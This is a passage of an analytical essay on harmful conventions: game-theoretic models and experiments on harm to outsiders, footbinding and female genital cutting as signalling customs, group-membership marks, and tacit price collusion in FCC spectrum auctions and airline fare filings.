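| Choose L | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 4 |

If a share x of a large population chooses H, then H earns 7x on average and L earns 5(1 − x). H does better whenever x is above 5/12, so its basin of attraction covers 7/12 (about 58%) of the starting points. H is also risk dominant, since it earns 3.5 against someone equally likely to choose either, while L earns 2.5. Rare mistakes therefore also favour H. If players consult 12 past choices, dislodging H takes at least seven mistakes, while dislodging L takes only five.

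None of these numbers depends on z, so the basin of H would be the same size even if z were −1,000. Total welfare does depend on z. It is 14 + z if both players choose H and 14 if both choose L, so H lowers the total whenever z is below zero. With z = −6, choosing H gives the two players an extra 2 each and leaves the third person 10 worse off, so the total falls from 14 to 8.

H is an excellent convention by the first two standards, because no other equilibrium gives the participants a higher payoff and H treats them equally. It is flawed only by a standard that includes the outsider.

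### Do people give up the extra 2?

The derivation assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, but real people may also care about other people's. Bland and Nikiforakis varied z in a series of one-shot games. They also gave participants an allocation task, in which each person chose between the two sets of payoffs without having to match anybody. When z was −8, only 20% chose the kinder split in the allocation task. In the games, a large majority chose to earn slightly more even if the outsider lost heavily. Many who had been generous in the allocation task acted as if they were selfish once they had to coordinate.

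The 2013 version concluded that harm to outsiders had "a limited effect on decisions". The journal version, *Coordination with third-party externalities* (Bland and Nikiforakis, 2015), instead reports "a significant impact". These conclusions are compatible, since an effect can be statistically clear and still leave most choices unchanged. The later version adds that people were more willing to pay to avoid causing a large loss than to avoid causing a small one or to produce a large gain. It also softens "a large majority" to "many", but still reports that people ignored large harms and that generous people behaved selfishly when trying to coordinate.

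Bradley (2015), in *Communication and Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities*, tested whether talking would help. He thought people might be ashamed to propose H openly. The participants were 90 students at NYU Abu Dhabi, 30 of them outsiders, and z was −6. In one condition, the two players could not communicate. In the other, each wrote a short message announcing and justifying their intended choice, and the computer delivered one of the two messages, picked at random.

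In the allocation task, 48% of the players preferred the kinder split. In the game, 50% chose L without messages and 48% chose it with them. Receivers followed the proposal 90% of the time, whether it was L or H. Shame seems to have had little effect, because only 5% of those who had preferred the selfish split proposed L. Switching to the act that was worse for the outsider was more common, as 20% of those who had preferred the kinder split proposed H.

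The experiment was small, with 20 choices in one condition and 40 in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of messages. Bradley also warns that students at a small university tend to know one another. His players were far more generous than Bland and Nikiforakis's, but their generosity might not have lasted. L spreads only if more than 58% of people choose it. If these students had kept playing and learned only from their own earnings, H would probably have taken over.

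### Why concern for the outsider may not be enough

Suppose each player values the outsider's payoff at a fraction a of their own. With z = −6, matching on H is worth 7 − 6a to each player and matching on L is worth 5 + 4a, so both prefer L if a is above 0.2.

Two players with a = ½ value matching on L at 7 and matching on H at only 4. But a player who expects the other to choose H still gets 4 by matching and nothing otherwise, so she chooses H too. H stops being an equilibrium only if a is above 7/6, which means caring more about a stranger's money than about one's own. If everyone had a = ½, the basin of H would shrink from 58% to 36%. Concern for outsiders can therefore do much more to prevent a harmful convention than to end one that people already expect each other to follow.

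Larger groups show how preferences and expectations combine. In *Gender, beliefs, and coordination with externalities*, Cason, Gangadharan and Grossman (2022) had Purdue University students play in groups of three, with a fourth person as the outsider. If all three made the selfish choice, each earned 7 and the outsider lost 16. If all three made the kind choice, each earned 5 and the outsider gained 4. Otherwise everyone got nothing. Before each of the 12 rounds, the three could chat anonymously for a minute.

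The chat almost eliminated failures to match, which occurred in 20 of 624 group decisions. Groups made the kind choice 300 times, or 48% of the time, close to the 45% of players who had individually chosen the kind split in an allocation task. The rate rose from 10% in groups where none of the three members had chosen the kind split individually to 93% in groups where all three had. Each additional kind member raised the chance of a kind choice by about 27 to 29 percentage points.

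Players also saw the sex of the other members in most rounds. Of all participants, 64% believed that women had been kinder in earlier sessions and only 13% believed that men had, but men and women did not differ significantly in the allocation task. All-female groups were still about 18 percentage points more likely to make the kind choice than all-male groups, after Cason and colleagues controlled for the members' own preferences and other characteristics. They attribute the difference to what people expected of each other. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect of kind members, because without those controls the gap was only 6 points and not statistically significant.

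In these experiments, players saw no results until the end, so they could not learn a convention from experience. The findings describe the expectations and preferences that people bring to a new situation, not which convention a population with the same concerns would settle on.

People may also care about something other than total welfare. In pilot sessions, Cason and colleagues offered two more choices in which kindness again cost each of the three players 2 and gave the outsider 20, for the same total gain of 14 as in the main experiment. The outsider would have ended up with 16 in one and 24 in the other, well above the players' 5, and only 16% of players chose to be kind. The players seem to have objected more to leaving someone much poorer than themselves than to wasting a gain. That kind of concern does little to protect an outsider who starts out rich.

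Harm to outsiders can even make participants cooperate more. *Conspiracy Against the Public* reports an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which defecting also contributed to a public good. Cooperation thus came at the public's expense, yet players cooperated more than in the same game without this effect. One possible explanation, from sociological theories, is that a bond between two people can grow stronger if outsiders would gain from its breakdown.

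### Taking turns as the outsider

One might expect people to learn to avoid H if those who benefit from it today are the outsiders tomorrow. Suppose that people from a large population meet in threes, that two of them play while the third is the outsider, and that everyone takes each role equally often. With z = −6, a person earns an average of (7 + 7 − 6)/3 = 2⅔ per meeting among H players and (5 + 5 + 4)/3 = 4⅔ among L players, so everyone would be better off under L.

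H still has the same basin as before. The harm a person suffers as an outsider depends on what others choose, so it is the same whether that person usually plays H or L. Like the smoke, it cancels out when the two are compared.

Changing roles makes a difference only if people who spare outsiders tend to be spared themselves. Suppose that with probability e a person meets only people who make the same choice, and otherwise meets people at random. A rare L player then averages 4⅔ in the sorted meetings. In the others, she earns nothing as a player, because nobody matches her, and loses 6 one time in three as the outsider, for an average of −2. L can invade a population of H players if

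4⅔e − 2(1 − e) > 2⅔

which holds when e is above 0.7. Both conditions are necessary. If roles never changed, L players who met only each other would still earn just 5, while H players earned 7, so no amount of sorting would help them.

Either a reputation for sparing outsiders or life in a small community could produce this kind of sorting. But the required value of e is high, and in many of the worst cases, such as burglary, the victim and the offender never swap roles.

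### Competition between groups

Groups that follow different conventions may also grow at different speeds. If each group includes its own outsiders, a group that follows L earns a total of 14 per meeting, and a group that follows H earns 8. L could then spread because groups that follow it attract more members, have more children or are imitated more often.

This route is more promising here than in the prisoner's dilemma. A group of cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma is always vulnerable to defectors inside it, so competition between groups has to work against selection within them. Here, L is a strict equilibrium, so a group that has settled on it tends to stay there unless a large share of its members switch at once.

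The result reverses if the outsiders belong to other groups. Two players who follow H then bring their own group 14, and two who follow L bring it only 10, so competition favours the groups that do the most damage to other groups. Skyrms describes group selection, kinship and repeated dealings as different ways of making cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. In this game, meeting one's own kind more often favours L only if the people who share a convention also share its victims' losses.

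### Outsiders who listen

The argument so far assumes that outsiders cannot respond. If house owners learned what the torches meant, they could come home or call the police. Suppose they foiled a fraction q of the burglaries that the signals would otherwise make possible. Each burglar would then earn 1 − q by using the code, compared with ½ if the partner chose a house at random and nobody interfered. Guessing would be better than using the code only if q exceeded ½, so occasional interference would not be enough to make the burglars abandon it.

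Outsiders who respond get their own equation, but that doesn't guarantee a good result. Rufus Johnstone's model of animals that watch each other's fights is an example. Hawks and doves compete in pairs for a prize, and the loser of a fight between two hawks suffers more harm than the prize is worth. Johnstone added eavesdroppers, which act as doves towards an animal that won its last contest and as hawks towards one that lost. Bystanders eventually compete themselves, so their eavesdropping affects what contestants gain from winning.

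*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) gives formulas for the mixture that selection produces. The table applies them to animals that meet at random, with a prize worth 3 and a loss of 4 for the loser of a fight.

| | Without eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 75% | 75% |
| Doves | 25% | 3.6% |
| Eavesdroppers | – | 21.4% |
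| Meetings that end in a fight | 56% | 72% |
| Average payoff | 0.375 | 0.06 |

Eavesdroppers avoid some fights, so fights are slightly rarer than the animals' rate of aggression would suggest. But eavesdropping also makes a victory worth more than the prize, because it frightens off later opponents who saw it. This increases the benefit of aggression, and the extra aggression causes more fights than eavesdroppers avoid. Each animal gains by watching the others, yet the average payoff falls by more than four fifths.

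Baker and colleagues found that eavesdropping generally increases conflict among relatives too. The exception is when the harm from fighting is only slightly greater than the value of the prize, eavesdroppers make many mistakes and the animals are moderately related. If the animals are closely related, they all play dove and fighting stops.

People can also change their signals to keep outsiders from understanding them. Paul Smaldino and Matthew Turner have studied covert signals, which show an affiliation to people who know what to look for but attract little attention from anyone else. If owners learn to read the torches, burglars with a less obvious signal will do better and others may copy them. But secrecy isn't proof of harm. Members of a persecuted minority have good reason to recognise each other without being noticed by outsiders who might harm them.

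Charging the participants for an outsider's loss is a more direct way to make that loss count, because the charge changes their payoffs and therefore the equations.

### Does survival justify a convention?

A norm can help those who follow it at the expense of society, as the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit pointed out in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977). The book explains many norms as solutions to problems such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects would both do better if neither confessed than if both did. A rule against informing on one's partner would solve the problem for the suspects, but the public would prefer that they confess. Explaining why such a rule exists does not show that outsiders should welcome it.

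Robert Sugden's *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986) argues that rules of property and cooperation can arise spontaneously, without claiming that they maximise the welfare of society. In his account, these rules still acquire moral force, because people who keep a convention want others to keep it too and resent those who break it. This plausibly explains what participants may feel they owe each other, but it gives an outsider no reason to respect the convention, since he gains nothing when the participants keep it. The lookout may have a fair complaint against his partner for ignoring the torch, but the owner of the house has a stronger complaint against both of them.

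Skyrms says that an evolutionary theory of the social contract does not establish what people ought to do or agree to. He adds that traditional theories of what contract rational people would accept don't establish this either, because theorists keep reaching different answers while each insists that any reasonable person would agree with theirs.

Skyrms is sceptical of the traditional theories, but they are still more useful to an outsider than the replicator equation. When z = −6, someone with an equal chance of being either player or the outsider would expect 4⅔ from L and 2⅔ from H, and so would choose L. People may reject this way of deciding, but it counts the outsider's loss, which the replicator equation cannot do.

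There is still a serious case for trusting evolved conventions, because they reflect what many people have learned from experience, often about drawbacks and risks that no reformer could list. In a Lewis game, selection never lowers the participants' average payoff, and their gains are part of total welfare. If side effects on outsiders were as often good as bad, h would average zero, and better communication would raise expected total welfare by as much as if there were no outsiders. Anyone who wants to abolish a convention should therefore have evidence that it does harm, beyond the fact that nobody designed it.

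The weak point is the assumption about side effects. The burglars' gain comes from the owner's loss, so they cannot succeed without doing harm. Experience cannot correct this, because the people who learn from it are not the ones who get hurt. There is much more reason to trust a rule like driving on the right, because most people who would suffer from a bad rule are drivers who have helped sustain it.

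Another reason for caution is that welfare falls while a convention is changing. In the game with z = −6, total welfare per meeting is 8 if everyone chooses H and 14 if everyone chooses L. If half the population has switched and people meet at random, half of all meetings fail and average welfare is 5.5. The lowest point, about 5.1, comes when 64% still choose H. These losses would matter a great deal if the population fell back to H. If the change lasted, 50 rounds of L would more than make up for even 100 rounds at the lowest point.

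## Harmful customs that work as signals

For about a thousand years, Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet so the girls could marry well. In parts of Africa, families still cut girls' genitals, often for the same reason. In both cases, families make a choice that injures the girl. The political theorist Gerry Mackie explained both practices as conventions that began as signs of a bride's fidelity. His account fits footbinding fairly well, but evidence from Sudan and Senegambia counts against the simplest version of his account of genital cutting.

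### How a sign of fidelity became a requirement

In footbinding, a family bent a girl's smaller toes under her foot when she was about six to eight and bandaged it tightly, so that the foot grew to only about four inches. Perhaps one girl in ten died, and the rest could barely walk. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argued that the practice took hold at the imperial court, where an emperor with thousands of consorts wanted to be sure that their children were his. Families who hoped to marry a daughter upwards copied the court, and poorer families copied them.

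Mackie proposed a similar origin for infibulation, the most severe form of genital cutting, which leaves only a small opening once the wound has healed. He linked it to the trade in female slaves around the Nile and the Red Sea. In 1609, for example, João dos Santos reported that people inland from Mogadishu infibulated young slaves, who then sold for more. The evidence for both origins is thin, but the rest of the theory doesn't depend on them.

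Most men never had a harem to guard, so Mackie also had to explain why the customs lasted. He compared the situation to an audience in which the tallest people sit in front and stand up to see better, so everyone behind them has to stand too. The others stay standing even after the tall people leave, because anyone who sits down alone can't see.

Once every family binds its daughters' feet, bound feet no longer show which bride is more likely to be faithful. This is pooling, as when everyone drinks beer for breakfast in Cho and Kreps's game. A groom's family may still take natural feet as a bad sign, and if nobody offers them a bride with natural feet, they never find out whether they are right.

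Mackie described other beliefs that survive because testing them seems too dangerous. Some groups in Nigeria, for example, believed that a baby would die if its head touched the clitoris during birth. Women who had been cut as children also had no basis for comparison. Women in Sudan told an interviewer that they urinated normally, but when she asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes.

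### The marriage game

*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, by the economists Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, expresses the argument as a game between families who have both sons and daughters. Some families cut their daughters and want cut wives for their sons, and the others do neither. A marriage adds b to a family's payoff but takes place only if both families follow the same practice. Cutting lowers a family's payoff by c, which is less than b. The table shows a family's payoff when b is 10 and c is 4.

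| | The other family cuts | The other family doesn't cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | 6 | −4 |
| Don't cut | 0 | 10 |

If every family cuts, a family that stops alone gets 0 instead of 6, although every family would get 10 if they all stopped together. If a share q of families cuts, a family that cuts gets 10q − 4 on average, and one that doesn't gets 10(1 − q). Cutting therefore has the higher payoff only if q is above 70%. The general threshold is (b + c)/2b, with b = 10 and c = 4 in this example.

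In the Stag Hunt the better convention was the risky one, but in this game not cutting is both better and safer. Against a family equally likely to do either, not cutting earns 5 and cutting earns 1. Rare mistakes should therefore favour not cutting in the very long run, and a population that started at random would be more likely to end up not cutting. The origin of the custom matters because something had to raise the share of families that cut above the tipping point.

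It is also surprising that the custom lasted so long. If families married only their closest neighbours, Ellison's argument would apply, and two adjacent families that stopped cutting could make the custom collapse quickly. The game can explain a lasting custom only if families look for partners over a wide area, or if something besides marriage also sustains the custom.

The girl is an outsider in this game because she chooses no act. But unlike the owner of the burgled house, she may benefit, through the marriage, and her parents usually care about her, so c already includes some of her pain.

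Suppose the harm to the daughter is 8 and her parents count half of it, so c is 4. If they counted all of it, c would be 8 and the tipping point would rise from 70% to 90%. But if every other family cut, the parents would still gain 2 by cutting and nothing by refusing. Parents can therefore care about their daughter as much as about themselves and still have her cut. If the harm were 15 and they counted 40% of it, they would gain 4 by cutting, even though the harm exceeded the value of the marriage.

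A girl may grow up to make this choice for her own daughter, and Mackie notes that women usually carry out and defend both customs. As when players take turns as the outsider, this change of role does little to protect the next girl, because a mother cannot undo her own injury by sparing her daughter.

### Did footbinding behave like a convention?

If a convention holds a practice in place, the practice should be nearly universal among families who intermarry, and it should end quickly once enough of them give it up. Footbinding did end quickly in many places. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the rate fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero by 1919. Mackie credited reformers who had parents pledge not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

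The anthropologist Hill Gates doubted that these reformers contributed much to the decline of footbinding outside the cities and the elite. Almost no one in her surveys remembered receiving the reformers' message directly. She found that footbinding was more common where women did work they could do with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and she argued that the custom declined when cheap factory goods replaced what they made.

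Mackie replied that her findings complement his, and the game shows how they could. If a daughter with bound feet can no longer earn much at home, binding costs her family more. As c rises from 4 towards 10, the tipping point rises from 70% towards 100%, so fewer families have to stop before the rest follow. A gradual economic change could therefore cause a sudden collapse. The speed of the decline fits a convention, but does not show what started the decline.

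Mackie had less direct evidence that genital cutting was a convention. In a Somali survey, people's place of residence predicted the type and frequency of cutting, but their parents' birthplaces did not. This suggests that families adapted to the local marriage market. Modernisation was not ending the practice in Sudan. Only 2% of women over 64 reported having their infibulation renewed after childbirth, compared with 54% of women aged 25 to 34.

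### Mixed communities in Sudan

Efferson and colleagues tested the convention account of female genital cutting in the Sudanese state of Gezira in 2013 and published their work in *Science* in 2015. If families in a community coordinate, nearly all of them should cut their daughters or nearly none should. Communities should therefore fall into two groups, with a clear gap between their rates of cutting.

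Parents may not answer questions about cutting truthfully, so the researchers looked for traces of henna on girls' toenails. Families in Gezira usually have girls cut before they start primary school at six, and they put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut. The traces on her toenails last several weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls, nearly all those starting school in 45 communities. During a routine medical examination, doctors also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local expression for cutting.

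One community had a rate of 100%. The others had rates between 0 and 100%, without the expected gap. The researchers compared a statistical model that assumed two kinds of community with one that gave every community its own rate. The two-kinds model had a relative weight of only about one in 86 billion.

Efferson and colleagues tested whether each community contained two separate marriage markets, one for families who cut and one for those who didn't. They asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and every community included some who said yes and some who said no. They then added separate marriage markets to the game, along with families who don't insist on a matching practice, and found that a mixture of cutting and non-cutting families was still never stable.

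Another 2,260 adults took an implicit association test, which measured how readily they connected drawings of cut and uncut girls with good or bad words. Their scores formed one cluster, rather than the two that opposing norms should have produced. The test did detect real differences, since people in communities with higher cutting rates had more positive associations with cut girls.

This is strong evidence that Gezira's families were not all stuck in the simple marriage game. The communities might have been moving from one convention to the other, but such changes should be fast, so it would be odd to find nearly all 45 partway through. Some girls may also have been cut after age six, which would lower the measured rates but should not by itself remove the gap.

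Expectations about other families could still influence some parents, as Efferson and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 40% of a community's families would cut whatever others did, 20% would never cut, and the remaining 40% have the payoffs in the table above. If this last group cuts, the rate is 80%, above their tipping point of 70%, so they continue. If they don't cut, the rate is 40%, and they have no reason to start. The same community could settle at either rate. If the mix of families varied from place to place, researchers might find rates like those in Gezira even though coordination had a large effect.

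In such a community, however, persuading the undecided families would not change the most committed ones. Vogt made a similar point in a University of Zurich statement, saying that some families have "important private reasons for cutting". These might include religious beliefs or ideas about what makes a girl feminine.

### The approval of older women

Families may also be trying to satisfy people other than future in-laws. In *Dynamics of change in the practice of female genital cutting in Senegambia*, Shell-Duncan, Wander and colleagues (2011) tested Mackie's theory with interviews and survey data from Senegal and The Gambia. The theory predicts that cutting is a condition of marriage and that families who intermarry will give it up together, so that their children can still find partners.

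Shell-Duncan and colleagues found little evidence that a woman had to be cut to marry. Cutting instead showed other women that she respected her elders and deserved a place in their social network. The network gave younger women support and older women authority over them. They agreed with Mackie that each family's choice depends on what others expect, but found that the expectations of other women mattered most. Those expectations can change too. In *The role of older women in contesting norms*, Shell-Duncan, Moreau and colleagues (2018) used focus groups in the same region to study how older women question the practice as well as uphold it.

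Mackie had already revised his theory by then. In a 2009 working paper for UNICEF, he and J. LeJeune still held that no family can easily stop genital cutting on its own, but they described the practice as a social norm and not only as a condition of marriage.

The revision fits Senegambia better, because approval can sustain a custom even where marriage doesn't depend on it. But it doesn't explain the results from Gezira. If b stands for the approval of people who share a family's practice, the payoffs and the tipping point are the same as before, and a community should still end up with nearly everyone cutting or nearly no one. To explain mixed communities, the theory must also assume that families differ in how much they want to cut or how much they care about approval.

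### Marks that show whom to trust

A woman who gains a place in a network by undergoing a painful procedure has shown that she belongs to it. The sociologists Przepiorka and Diekmann argue in *Parochial cooperation and the emergence of signalling norms* (2021) that many wasteful or harmful customs signal group membership, including elaborate tattoos, clothes that restrict movement and life-threatening contests. Przepiorka defines a signalling norm, in his conference paper *Signaling Norms*, as one that people follow to show their membership in a group and commitment to it. He contrasts such norms with rules against smoking, which arise because people want to limit the harm they do to each other.

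In Przepiorka and Diekmann's trust game, one player decides whether to trust another, who then honours or abuses that trust. Patient people will honour trust and impatient people won't. If only patient people find a costly signal worthwhile, it shows whom to trust. According to Holdahl and Wu's summary of the result, the signal benefits the group as a whole only if patient people are rare enough. If they are common, people would mostly trust each other without the signal, so sending it is largely wasteful.

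*Signals of belonging* (Macanovic, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2024) adapts this game to two groups in conflict. Two members of the same group who trust and cooperate get 40 each. Someone who trusts a member of the other group gets 5, and the person who abuses that trust gets 35. Without trust, both get 20. A person can pay to display a mark, such as a dialect or a tattoo, that only their own group recognises and nobody else can fake.

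Without marks, trusting a stranger is worthwhile if the chance α that the stranger belongs to one's own group satisfies 40α + 5(1 − α) > 20, that is, if α is above about 43%. When people meet at random, members of a majority therefore trust everyone and members of a minority trust no one. Minority members lose nothing by starting to trust people who display the mark, so marks can spread from a few accidental users. Majority members who trust only marked people lose the benefit of trusting unmarked members of their own group. In a group that makes up 70% of the population, requiring the mark becomes worthwhile only once about 68% of members display it.

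Macanovic and colleagues simulated 500 agents who copied more successful members of their own group for 20,000 rounds. They varied the sizes of the groups and how much a mark lowered its user's payoff (0, 1, 3 or 5), and ran each combination 20 times. When a mark lowered the payoff by 3 and agents experimented fairly often, most minorities that made up 20% to 40% of the population adopted it, but majorities did not. When marks did not lower the payoff, majorities of 60% or 70% adopted them too.

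The table shows who gains and who loses, calculated from the same payoffs. The calculation assumes that the minority makes up 30% of the population, marks are free, and people are equally likely to be in either role.

| | Average payoff in the minority | Average payoff in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses marks | 25.25 | 31.75 |
| Only the minority uses them | 31.25 | 31.75 |
| Both groups use them | 26.00 | 34.00 |

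When the minority adopts a mark, its members can trust each other, and the majority loses nothing because the minority never trusted it. When the majority follows, its members stop trusting strangers, which lowers each minority member's payoff by 5.25. The majority's total gain equals the minority's total loss. For a minority smaller than about 27%, this loss outweighs the earlier gain, leaving its members worse off than if nobody used marks. Macanovic and colleagues also found that free marks could leave minorities worse off.

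In this model the minority loses only the chance to cheat people who trust it, which is hardly an injustice. The more serious loss might come after the conflict, if abusing trust no longer benefited anyone. Members of different groups could then cooperate and get 30 each, but they would continue to get 20 if everyone still insisted on a familiar mark.

Marks can also endanger the people who display them. When Macanovic and colleagues let outsiders recognise marks and refuse to trust anyone with the wrong one, fewer small minorities adopted them. In a real conflict, enemies might attack people they recognise by the same tattoo or accent that reassures friends.

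### A wasteful signal that can win a war

People also use signals to choose partners within a group, and this can affect how fast the group grows. Holdahl and Wu (2021), in *Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms*, model two populations with high and low types. People inherit their type and pair up to raise offspring or find food. The table shows how many offspring each person has.

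| | With a high-type partner | With a low-type partner |
|---|---|---|
| High type | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Low type | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In one population, people cannot tell the types apart, so they pair at random. In the other, high types find each other by using a signal that reduces their offspring by 0.10. This leaves them with 1.05 offspring each, more than the 0.90 they would have with a low-type partner. Low types don't copy the signal because signalling would leave them with only 0.75 offspring, even with a high-type partner, compared with 0.80 if they stay with their own type.

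Both populations start with 20% high types. At first the signalling population does slightly better, averaging 0.85 offspring compared with 0.838, because its high types no longer waste opportunities on low-type partners. But high types eventually take over in both populations. The signal is then useless and reduces the senders' offspring, yet a high type that stopped sending it would end up with one of the few remaining low types. The signalling population now grows by 5% a generation, compared with 15% for the population without signals, which begins to grow faster around generation 13 and becomes larger around generation 21.

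Holdahl and Wu then model a war between the populations, in which each person kills a fixed number of opponents per generation. The signalling population can win if war comes early, while it is still larger, and if weapons are efficient enough to finish the war before the other side outgrows it. In one simulation, the signalling population was still slightly larger when war began in generation 20, but it lost, with each person killing 0.2 opponents per generation. Signalling also does better if it is less harmful to those who send the signal or if high types are rare at the start.

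The model is an illustration, and Holdahl and Wu did not test it against historical wars. The result also depends on keeping the populations apart. If high types who signal and high types who don't live in one population, those who don't signal eventually take over. And if people occasionally send the wrong signal, high types no longer choose to signal once nearly everyone is a high type, though mistaken signals still cause a little waste.

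If the signalling population wins the war, its custom survives because its members killed everyone who lived without it. A wasteful custom could therefore be common among the survivors of past wars, even though people would have been better off with neither the custom nor the war.

### Who pays for the signal

Harmful customs can waste effort, injure children or cause losses to an excluded group, and learning limits these harms to different degrees. The people who signal bear the wasted effort, so it lowers the payoffs that decide whether the custom spreads. In Macanovic and colleagues' game, a group that makes up 10% of the population cannot sustain a mark that costs more than 2, while a group that makes up 30% can sustain one that costs up to 6. People who choose a costly ritual for themselves may also value it more than an observer would expect. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation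 in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* reports that committed members thought the ritual's benefits, especially supernatural ones, outweighed its high cost.

An injured child's loss counts only as much as her parents care about it, and even full concern may not outweigh the value of a marriage. The loss to an excluded group doesn't count at all. A group member who cheats outsiders even gains from harming them, getting 35 instead of 20.

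Making a signal less burdensome can therefore reduce one harm and increase another. Replacing a dangerous initiation with a harmless badge would spare members the injury. But in Macanovic and colleagues' simulations, the burden of displaying marks also kept majorities from adopting them. When that burden was removed, some majorities began to trust only their own members, which left minorities worse off.

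## Price signals between sellers

Sellers can keep their prices high without agreeing to do so, which economists call tacit collusion. Each keeps its price up because it expects the others to do the same, as in Lewis's example of firms that follow a price leader. The sellers profit from this convention at the buyers' expense. To establish it, they have to settle on a price and on when to change it. Discussing this openly would be illegal, so some companies have used prices and bids as signals instead.

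### Why raising a price is a costly signal

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a simple model of a market with two sellers, who each pay 1 for every unit they sell. If their prices are p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100v₁ / (v₁ + v₂ + 1), where vᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ))

A lower price attracts the other seller's customers and people who would otherwise buy nothing. The table applies this formula to four pairs of prices. The buyers' gain is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay. In this model, that gain is 25 ln(v₁ + v₂ + 1).

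| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 116 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 | 45.7 | 107 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.92, seller 2 charges 1.47 | 11.8 | 36.8 | 59.0 | 108 |

If the sellers met only once, both would charge 1.47, the only Nash equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both businesses would charge 1.92. At the monopoly price, the sellers together earn about 23 more than at the competitive price and the buyers are 39 worse off, so total welfare is 16 lower.

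Buyers have more power than the owner of a burgled house because they can refuse to buy, and the risk of losing them keeps sellers from charging even more than 1.92. But the remaining buyers' losses do not reduce the sellers' profits.

When both sellers charge 1.92, either can raise its profit from 33.8 to 41.2 by cutting its price to 1.66. If the other responds by charging 1.47 from then on, both earn 22.3 in every later round. The cut therefore doesn't pay if a seller values profit in the next round at more than (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 39%, of the same profit now.

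Patient sellers could sustain many other prices in the same way, so they need a way to choose one. In a Lewis game, the sender can try a new signal without losing any payoff, but a seller who alone raises its price from 1.47 to 1.92 sees its profit fall to 11.8 while its rival's rises to 36.8. Both sellers want higher prices, but each would prefer the other to raise its price first.

### Bids that end in a market number

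Bidders in an auction can use similar signals to keep prices low. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile communications, three in each of 493 numbered markets. Bidding stayed open on every licence until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Bids often ran into the millions of dollars, so a company could use the last three digits of a bid to name a market at almost no cost.

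*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how the telephone company USWest did this when competing with McLeod for Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). McLeod already held the highest bids for Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000, and Marshalltown, Iowa, at $56,000.

| Round | Market | Bidder | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Rochester | McLeod | $795,000 |
| 59 | Rochester | USWest | $875,000 |
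| 59 | Waterloo | USWest | $313,378 |
| 60 | Waterloo | McLeod | $345,000 |
| 62 | Rochester | McLeod | $963,000 |
| 64 | Rochester | USWest | $1,059,000 |
| 64 | Marshalltown | USWest | $62,378 |
| 65 | Marshalltown | McLeod | $69,000 |

McLeod had to bid $58,000 more to win back Waterloo, and the digits 378 identified Rochester as the market it was being punished for bidding on. After the same thing happened in Marshalltown, McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester.

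Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and found 37 episodes of retaliation. Bidders used market numbers in 23 of these and got the licence they wanted in 12 of the 23. They retaliated without numbers in the other 14 and succeeded in seven. The success rates were similar, but the numbers may still have helped, because Cramton and Schwartz counted retaliation without them only when its purpose was already clear.

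The US government bore the losses, which may have been large. Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three types of licence, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. However, the licences that bidders won directly after signalling were not noticeably cheaper than others. Cramton and Schwartz argue that companies signal where competition is fiercest, and that the threat of retaliation may lower prices elsewhere too. This is plausible, but the six companies might also have paid less for other reasons, and the evidence that they were signalling is circumstantial.

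### Fares that nobody could buy yet

US airlines found a way to propose a price rise without losing any customers. They sent their fares to the jointly owned Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which passed them on to all the airlines and to travel agents' booking systems. An airline could attach a "first ticket date" to a fare, the future date when it would supposedly go on sale, and could postpone or withdraw the fare before then.

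The US government sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company in 1992. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), an airline would file higher fares with a future first ticket date, the day tickets at those fares could first be sold. Other airlines accepted by filing the same fares or made a counterproposal by filing different ones. The airlines kept postponing the date until all the significant ones had filed the same increase.

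Airlines also used footnote codes to link fares on different routes. In April 1989, American offered discounts on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta responded by offering them on all its flights on that route. American wanted fewer discounts, so it filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs. It gave the fares on both routes the same footnote code and an expiry date a few days away. A Delta employee called this "obvious retaliation". Delta then limited its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew its fares between Dallas and Atlanta. Many travellers between Dallas and Chicago paid up to $138 more for a round trip as a result.

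American used its codes as USWest used its digits, to show a rival which market it was being punished for. Passengers could not follow the exchange, because travel agents' systems showed fares for one route at a time and left out the codes.

The government identified more than 50 such agreements. An economist working for it estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it affected. The airlines settled without a trial and admitted nothing, so no court tested these claims. But Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared routes that the case was more likely to affect with routes it was less likely to affect, and found that fares fell in response to the investigation, which supports the claim that the airlines had been keeping fares up.

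### Petrol in Perth

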